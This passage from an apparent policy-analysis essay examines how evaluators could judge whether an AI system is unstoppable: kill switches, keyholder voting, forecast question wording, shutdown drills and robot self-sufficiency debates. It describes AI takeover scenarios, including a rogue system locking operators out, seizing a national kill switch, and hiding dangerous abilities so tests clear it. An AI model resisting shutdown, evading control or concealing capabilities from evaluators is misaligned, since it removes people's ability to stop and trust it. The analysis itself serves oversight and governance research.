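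Developers might also use a moving threshold to shift responsibility. A company whose system proved unstoppable could say that the system was harmless in itself and that governments should have built an off switch. But a company can find out what defences exist when it releases a system, much as someone releasing a virus can find out how many people are immune. If those defences are inadequate, the company has a reason to wait.

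The worry is more serious if evaluators count defences that exist only as plans. A company could then get its system approved because a government has promised to open a shutdown centre next year. Evaluators can prevent this by counting only measures that are in place and have been tested under realistic conditions.

Several parties can also share responsibility. Suppose a company raises a system's capability from 70 to 78 in the same year that a government's budget cuts lower the threshold from 80 to 75. The system would still be stoppable if either the upgrade or the cuts had not happened, so neither party can excuse itself by pointing to the other. A test based only on capability would miss the government's part.

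Governments could use shutdown powers to silence critics or ruin companies they dislike, and the June order shows how quickly one government can act without a settled standard. Barnett and Scher acknowledge part of this risk. They rate the danger that the world gets stuck with harmful values or a stable authoritarian regime as "Mid" even in their preferred scenario of an Off Switch and a halt, where they rate loss of control, misuse and war as "Low". Barnett and colleagues list tracking leading researchers and monitoring their computers among the possible controls and concede that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

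An attacker could also take control of a national AI kill switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A system that controlled the switch might do worse by turning off defensive AI and hospitals while it kept running elsewhere. A switch therefore raises the threshold for unstoppability only if the people defending against the system are more likely than the system to control the switch.

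Dividing control among several keyholders reduces some of these risks. Suppose five people hold keys to a shutdown system. Each independently has a 10% chance of voting to use it when they shouldn't and a 10% chance of failing to vote for it when they should.

| Votes needed to shut down | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of missing a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
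| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule protects well against independent mistakes, but much less against a government that appoints all five keyholders or an AI system that deceives them all with the same false report. The keyholders should therefore answer to different institutions and have separate sources of information. The US bill contains milder safeguards, including an appeal to a court and a report to Congress after every order.

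Abuse would also make the switch less effective. If a government shut down AI services during an election, people would have a good reason to buy unregistered chips and run models abroad, and fewer of them would obey a later order in a real emergency. This would lower the threshold for unstoppability on the feasibility reading. It would also lower it on the literal reading, because unregistered chips are harder to find even when everyone agrees to a shutdown. Anyone who wants shutdown powers to work against a dangerous AI therefore has a practical reason to want strict limits on their use.

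This argument is about which ways of raising the threshold are worth their drawbacks, and it doesn't show that the threshold is fixed. It gives some support to measures that involve little power over people, such as manual alternatives in hospitals and better security for model weights.

### A reference year or a dated verdict

An evaluator can deal with a moving threshold by judging every system, whenever it was built, against the institutions and defences of a single date, such as December 2026. If a system then counted as stoppable and its successor as unstoppable, the difference would have to come from the AI. Economists similarly measure output in the prices of a single year so that they don't mistake inflation for growth.

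Judging AI systems against the defences of 2026 becomes less useful as time passes. Those defences would include the defensive models and software repairs of that year, and a system built ten years later would probably defeat them easily, even if people in 2036 could stop it without much trouble. Almost every advanced system would eventually count as unstoppable. The verdict could also make a system seem easier to stop than it is. If governments had disbanded their response teams since 2026, a system that the world could have stopped then might be unstoppable by the time it was built.

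The alternative is to judge each system against the world of its own time and report the verdict with its date and assumptions. This suits officials, who have to decide whether people could stop a system if it went into use now. But verdicts from different years are hard to compare, because a difference between them might come from the system, the defences or both. Readers may also repeat a verdict without its date.

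A dated verdict is better for any decision about deployment. A verdict against a fixed reference year is useful as a second figure for researchers who follow AI progress over several years, provided they replace the reference year when it gets too old. Reporting both can show where a change came from. Suppose a system scores 85 on the invented index, the threshold in 2026 was 80, and better defences have since raised it to 90. The system is unstoppable by the 2026 standard but can be stopped today, so its users are relying on the defences that governments have built since then.

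That system should not keep its clean verdict indefinitely. An evaluator can name in advance the events that would require a new assessment, such as the publication of the model's weights, the closure of a response team, or the discovery that the system runs on much smaller computers than expected. Even without such an event, the verdict should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because hardware spreads and staff leave without announcement.

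## Running the whole test and writing it as a forecast question

Suppose an evaluator is judging an AI system that runs in large data centres in several countries and may have copies elsewhere. The system meets the first condition of prepotence, so the verdict depends on whether people could stop it. The evaluator sets the success bar at 0.8 and finds three plans worth considering.

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost as a share of annual world output | Time |
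|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer shuts down its own machines | 0.40 | 0.1% | 3 days |
| 2. The host states close all large data centres | 0.70 | 3% | 30 days |
| 3. All governments shut down the internet and the power grids | 0.90 | 25% | 60 days |

The chances of success apply only if everyone a plan needs has agreed to take part. For brevity, the only cost in this example is money. In a world economy of about $115 trillion a year, plan 1 costs roughly $115 billion and plan 3 roughly $29 trillion. A real assessment would also need a limit on deaths, which could easily rule out plan 3.

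### Four verdicts on one system

| Who acts | Cost ceiling | Time window | Plans available | Chance of stopping it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humanity | Anything people could survive | None | 1, 2 and 3 | At least 0.90 | Stoppable |
| Developer alone | 1% | 14 days | 1 | 0.40 | Unstoppable |
| Host states and developer | 10% | 90 days | 1 and 2 | 0.70 to 0.82 | Depends on correlation |
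| Host states and developer, after preparation | 10% | 90 days | 1 and 2 | 0.85 to 0.91 | Stoppable |

Humanity and the developer get opposite verdicts, but their rows differ in three settings. Changing one setting at a time shows which ones matter. The developer would fail even with unlimited time and money, because plan 1 is the only plan it can carry out. Humanity would fail under either the 1% ceiling or the 14-day window, because either limit leaves only plan 1. An official who wants to change the developer's verdict therefore has to bring in more participants.

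The host states and the developer can try plan 1 and then plan 2. Trying both takes 33 days and costs 3.1% of annual output. If the two failures are independent, both plans fail with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and the chance of stopping the system is 0.82. If plan 1 succeeds only in cases where plan 2 would also have succeeded, trying plan 1 first doesn't raise the chance above plan 2's 0.70.

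That overlap is quite likely here. Plan 1 works if every copy is on the developer's machines. If those machines are in large data centres, closing all large data centres would also shut down those copies. Plan 1 adds something only where plan 2 would fail for another reason, such as a host state delaying the closure.

A small overlap between the two plans' failures can change the verdict. To reach 0.8 overall, plan 2 needs at least a two-in-three chance of working after plan 1 has failed. The evaluator put its chance at 70% before either plan was tried, so a drop of less than four percentage points is enough to classify the system as unstoppable. That drop corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between the two failures, and nobody can estimate a correlation that precisely for an event that has never happened. The evaluator should report the range from 0.70 to 0.82 and explain what it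 depends on.

Now suppose the host states compile a register of AI chips and practise the closure, which raises plan 2's chance of success to 0.85. Plan 2 now passes the bar by itself, so the correlation no longer matters and the system has become stoppable, even though its code hasn't changed.

This assumes that the states agree to act. On the feasibility reading, suppose they have only an 80% chance of agreeing in time, and the developer can still act alone if they don't. The chance of stopping the system is 81% if the plans' failures are independent and 76% if plan 1 works only in cases where plan 2 would also work, so the verdict again depends on how correlated the failures are.

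### Wording the question

A usable question specifies all these settings in advance. If the question is only "Will AI be unstoppable by 2029?", both the forecaster and anyone who reads the answer have to guess them.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI system in use on the closing date, including a collection of separate systems |
| Size of the change | At least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth so far |
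| What people must stop | The change itself, so that what remains is too small to meet the size condition |
| Who acts | The ten states with the most AI computing power, together with the developer |
| Coordination | All of them agree to act, and know that the others agree |
| Means | Institutions, equipment and controllable AI that exist on the closing date |
| Cost ceiling | 10% of a year's world output and one million deaths |
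| Time window | 90 days from the closing date |
| Success bar | 0.8 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2028 |
| Resolver | A named panel, independent of the developer |
| If nobody tries to stop it | The panel estimates the chance that the best available plan would have worked |

The headline question could then be short: "On 31 December 2028, will any AI system be in use that would transform the Earth and that these states could not stop?" A forecaster who dislikes an entry can change it and publish a second forecast. It would be especially useful to ask the same people for forecasts with and without the assumption of agreement, because the difference shows how much of the risk they attribute to politics.

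The closest published forecast seems to be from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. In January 2026, she gave a 0.5% chance of "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year. She uses the phrase to mean that a population of AI systems is operating outside the control of any person or organisation and is "robust against even highly-coordinated efforts by the US military" to destroy or recapture it.

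Her wording specifies the collective and how well it coordinates, but leaves out cost, time and the threshold for success. Her definition is also broader than prepotence in one way and narrower in another. A system that defeated the US military might still lose to all the world's states acting together, so some events that meet her definition would not involve prepotent AI. Her definition also excludes an AI system that obeys a small group whom nobody else could stop. The 0.5% figure is therefore no substitute for a forecast of prepotent AI.

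### When nobody tries

Most AI systems will never face a serious attempt to stop them. The question is about what would have happened in such an attempt, so there will usually be no event to check a forecast against.

The organisers could cancel the question if nobody attempts a shutdown. This is fair to forecasters, but it excludes nearly every case. The few that remain would also be unusual, because governments would mostly attempt a large shutdown when they were desperate or very confident.

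Counting the system as stoppable by default is worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unstoppable system will exist on the closing date, and a 20% chance that anyone would try to stop it. If only a failed attempt can produce a "yes", a forecaster who wants a good score should answer 2%, and readers will think the risk is a fifth of what the forecaster believes. A system so persuasive that nobody ever opposed it would be counted as stoppable.

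It is better to have a panel judge a hypothetical attempt to stop the system. Each member would estimate the chance that the best available plan would have worked within the limits, and the question would resolve to "yes" if the median estimate was below 0.8 for at least one system that meets the size condition. Whoever writes the question should state in it that forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion.

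If somebody does try, the panel should still decide, because one attempt is limited evidence about a probability. Suppose the members think the best plan is equally likely to have a 90% or a 40% chance of working. A success raises the probability that the 90% figure is right from 50% to 69%, and a failure lowers it to 14%. A failed attempt may also have used a poor plan, or used a good one too late.

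There might also be nobody left to resolve the question. Forecasters who care only about their scores have no reason to allow for outcomes in which everyone is dead, which pushes their answers down. The question above reduces this problem by asking about a system's prospects on the closing date, when its effects may be far from complete.

The choice of resolver matters even for simple facts. When Cotra reviewed her predictions for 2025, she found that she had badly underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies. The organisers' figures implied that revenue had grown almost sevenfold in a year. But a friend of hers who looked into it thought the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, not $4.5 billion, which would make the growth less than fivefold and her error much smaller. A question about a hypothetical shutdown therefore needs to name its source for every fact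 that someone could look up, such as the list of host states.

For predictions that are hard to test, Cotra relies on the judgement of friends who understand current AI, which is reasonable for a personal forecast. But if a licence depends on the answer, the panel should include people who run power grids and data centres as well as people who evaluate AI. The developer should give evidence but not vote.

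### Drills and conditional forecasts

A panel can do more than guess if governments have rehearsed the cheaper plans. In a drill, one team could hide copies of a harmless program on rented servers and volunteers' computers, and another could have 30 days to find and remove them all. To be 95% confident that the responders succeed at least 80% of the time, an evaluator would need 14 successes in 14 drills, because a team with an 80% success rate would succeed in all 14 only about 4% of the time. Fourteen month-long drills in a row would take more than a year, and the defences might change in the meantime.

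The hidden program would not bribe the responders or break into their computers, so a successful drill is only weak evidence that they could remove a capable adversary. A failed drill is stronger evidence that they couldn't, since a real system would usually be harder to remove. The exception is when a drill fails because a company refuses to admit the inspectors, as it might well admit them in an emergency. Nobody can rehearse plan 3 in full, because that would cost a quarter of the world's annual output, so its figure of 0.90 will always rest on judgement and tests of small parts.

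A survey by METR (2025) suggests how to connect drills with verdicts. METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, what would follow from several hypothetical evaluation results. One question was how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027.

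A panel on unstoppability could likewise state before a drill how likely plan 2 is to work if responders find 95% of the hidden copies, and how likely if they find only 60%. Members would then find it hard to reinterpret the results to suit the verdict they prefer. The estimates could still be wrong, and eighteen people who read the same reports may well make the same mistakes.

### Milestones short of unstoppability

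Forecasters could instead predict something related to unstoppability that is easier to observe. Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. They would also need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran out.

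In January 2026 Cotra thought this milestone might be reached within five years and more likely than not would be within ten, with a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. It depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do, because even very capable systems might not last long if humans had kept all the maintenance jobs. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work almost as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important in the future.

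Three months later, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, described three levels that AI can reach in any sector:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without any humans, however little. Farming has not reached this level, because tractors make farmers far more productive but would grow nothing without them.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the humans would.
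- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output. Chess is already there, since a human partner only adds to a computer's costs.

Applying each level to AI research and to AI production gives six milestones. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. In April, Cotra thought AI research would probably reach adequacy within a couple of years and might already have done so. She expected parity in research perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production.

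These milestones are hard to observe. Cotra admits that we won't easily know when research reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to machines that could barely do it. Parity has the same problem, since no company will dismiss its whole staff as a test. But part of the system can be tested. A chip maker could run one factory without staff for a week, whereas no government can shut down the whole world for a week.

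The Redwood Research article adds a milestone closer to unstoppability, which requires parity in winning wars as well as in making and running AI. Its median date for this milestone is late 2034. Unlike self-sufficiency, the milestone accounts for human opposition. But AI could contribute more than humans to fighting wars and still be unable to defeat humans who have AI of their own.

All these forecasts are already old, and those that put research parity around 2030 now look too late. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right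 now* (2026) that, taken at face value, this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The new evidence bears less directly on mines and power stations, which are the main subject of disagreement.

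### Cotra and Lee on robots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further away. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots would also have to match the human hand's fine control and dense sense of touch. They would need to be durable too, because a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't substitute for a worker whose body can last for decades and heal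 its own cuts.

Cotra suspects today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful fairly quickly, and companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year. She also thinks very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

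Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error.

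Current production figures support Lee's caution. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that humanoid robot production is still tiny and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the current rapid growth is probably unrepresentative. It still treats the growth as some evidence, because humanoids are scaling up faster than many products did at a similar stage. But Cotra's case rests mostly on how capable AI will become, and the events of 2026 have supported her view on that. Neither can show how quickly a much more capable AI could solve the problems of hands and repairs.

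For the unstoppability test, how many people AI still needs may matter more than when that number reaches zero. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the figure over time. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He expects this would take far more than a few thousand people, because some jobs have to be done in specific places, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

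The fewer workers the AI needs, the more complete a strike against it has to be. Cotra observes that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors start to matter. Forecasting how many workers the AI will need would therefore be more useful to an evaluator than forecasting when it will become fully self-sufficient.

### Why self-sufficiency is a different property

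AI could be unstoppable without being self-sufficient. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while humans still did essential physical work. This is easy to imagine on the feasibility reading, because some people would probably keep working through a strike.

The AI's need for human workers makes it stoppable only if people can stop it before it completes an irreversible change. On the literal reading, those workers would all stop work at once, but the AI might finish before the strike took effect. Suppose its machines can run for two years without maintenance and it needs six months to change the atmosphere irreversibly. The strike would then shut it down eighteen months too late.

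Self-sufficiency does not make AI unstoppable either. Goats on an island can feed themselves and multiply without help from people, yet people have removed them from many islands. Similarly, a self-sufficient AI population might occupy a single industrial site with its own mine, chip factory and power station. It would keep running if every human died, but an air raid might destroy it. An AI population could therefore meet Cotra's definition, which concerns survival without people, and still fail the unstoppability clause, which concerns survival when people fight back.

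The machines might also reliably shut down when told to, in which case people could stop them, however little the machines need human labour. This is true even after AI systems reach supremacy in AI production. By then, Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to". An evaluator who treats that milestone as proof of unstoppability assumes that the systems would resist shutdown.

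Self-sufficiency is still worth forecasting because it eliminates one important family of plans. An evaluator who learns that AI is self-sufficient should assign a near-zero chance of success to any strike or maintenance boycott, then rerun the test with the remaining plans.

### Errors in each direction

An evaluator can mistake an unstoppable system for a stoppable one, or the reverse. Critch and Krueger describe a case of the first error in which a system is prepotent before its release and its developers don't notice, either because they never assessed it or because they assessed it incorrectly.

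Testing can make it more likely that a system's prepotence goes unrecognised. If developers reject every system that displays dangerous abilities, any system that has such abilities but doesn't display them will still pass. Critch and Krueger point out that this could happen through selection alone, without any intention to deceive. They add that a system whose prepotence goes unrecognised is also more likely to be unsurvivable, because its developers designed their safety measures for a weaker system.

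In the worked example, suppose the system can run on ordinary computers but never did so in tests. Plan 2's true chance of working might then be 0.50 instead of 0.85. Even if the failures of plans 1 and 2 are independent, the chance of stopping the system is only 0.70, and the "stoppable" verdict is wrong. A panel that relied on the same tests would make the same mistake, so the forecast question should let the panel correct its answer if new evidence appears within, say, two years.

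An official can decide how much evidence to require by comparing what the two errors cost. Let *u* be the probability that a system is unstoppable, *L* the loss from releasing it if it is, and *M* the loss from refusing to release it if it is not. Refusal has the lower expected loss if

*u* > *M* / (*L* + *M*).

If releasing an unstoppable system would be 100 times as bad as refusing a stoppable one, the official should refuse whenever *u* is above 1/101, or about 1%. For a system that might cause extinction, the ratio could be far larger, which would make the acceptable risk far smaller.

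As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate systems are unstoppable, and a test correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Systems | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable | 18 | 2 |
| Stoppable | 98 | 882 |

About 0.2% of the cleared systems are unstoppable, which is below the 1% limit. But if some systems hide their abilities and the test catches only half of the unstoppable ones, 10 of the 892 cleared systems, or 1.1%, are unstoppable. That is above the limit, so a clean result is no longer enough to justify release.

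The test also flags 98 stoppable systems, more than five times as many as the unstoppable ones it catches. Refusing them all would deprive people of useful technology, and developers would soon stop taking the test seriously. A slower and more thorough second test for flagged systems would reduce these problems without clearing any more systems at the first stage.

After release, wrongly calling a system unstoppable becomes the more dangerous error, because people who believe it may not try a plan that would have worked. If they wrongly believe the system is stoppable, they may try a plan that fails and lose what it costs. Plan 1 costs 0.1% of a year's output, so the developer should attempt it even if its chance of success is closer to 4% than 40%. An official could therefore reasonably refuse to license a system because people might be unable to stop it, but still order its shutdown if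 somebody released it anyway, because the shutdown might succeed.
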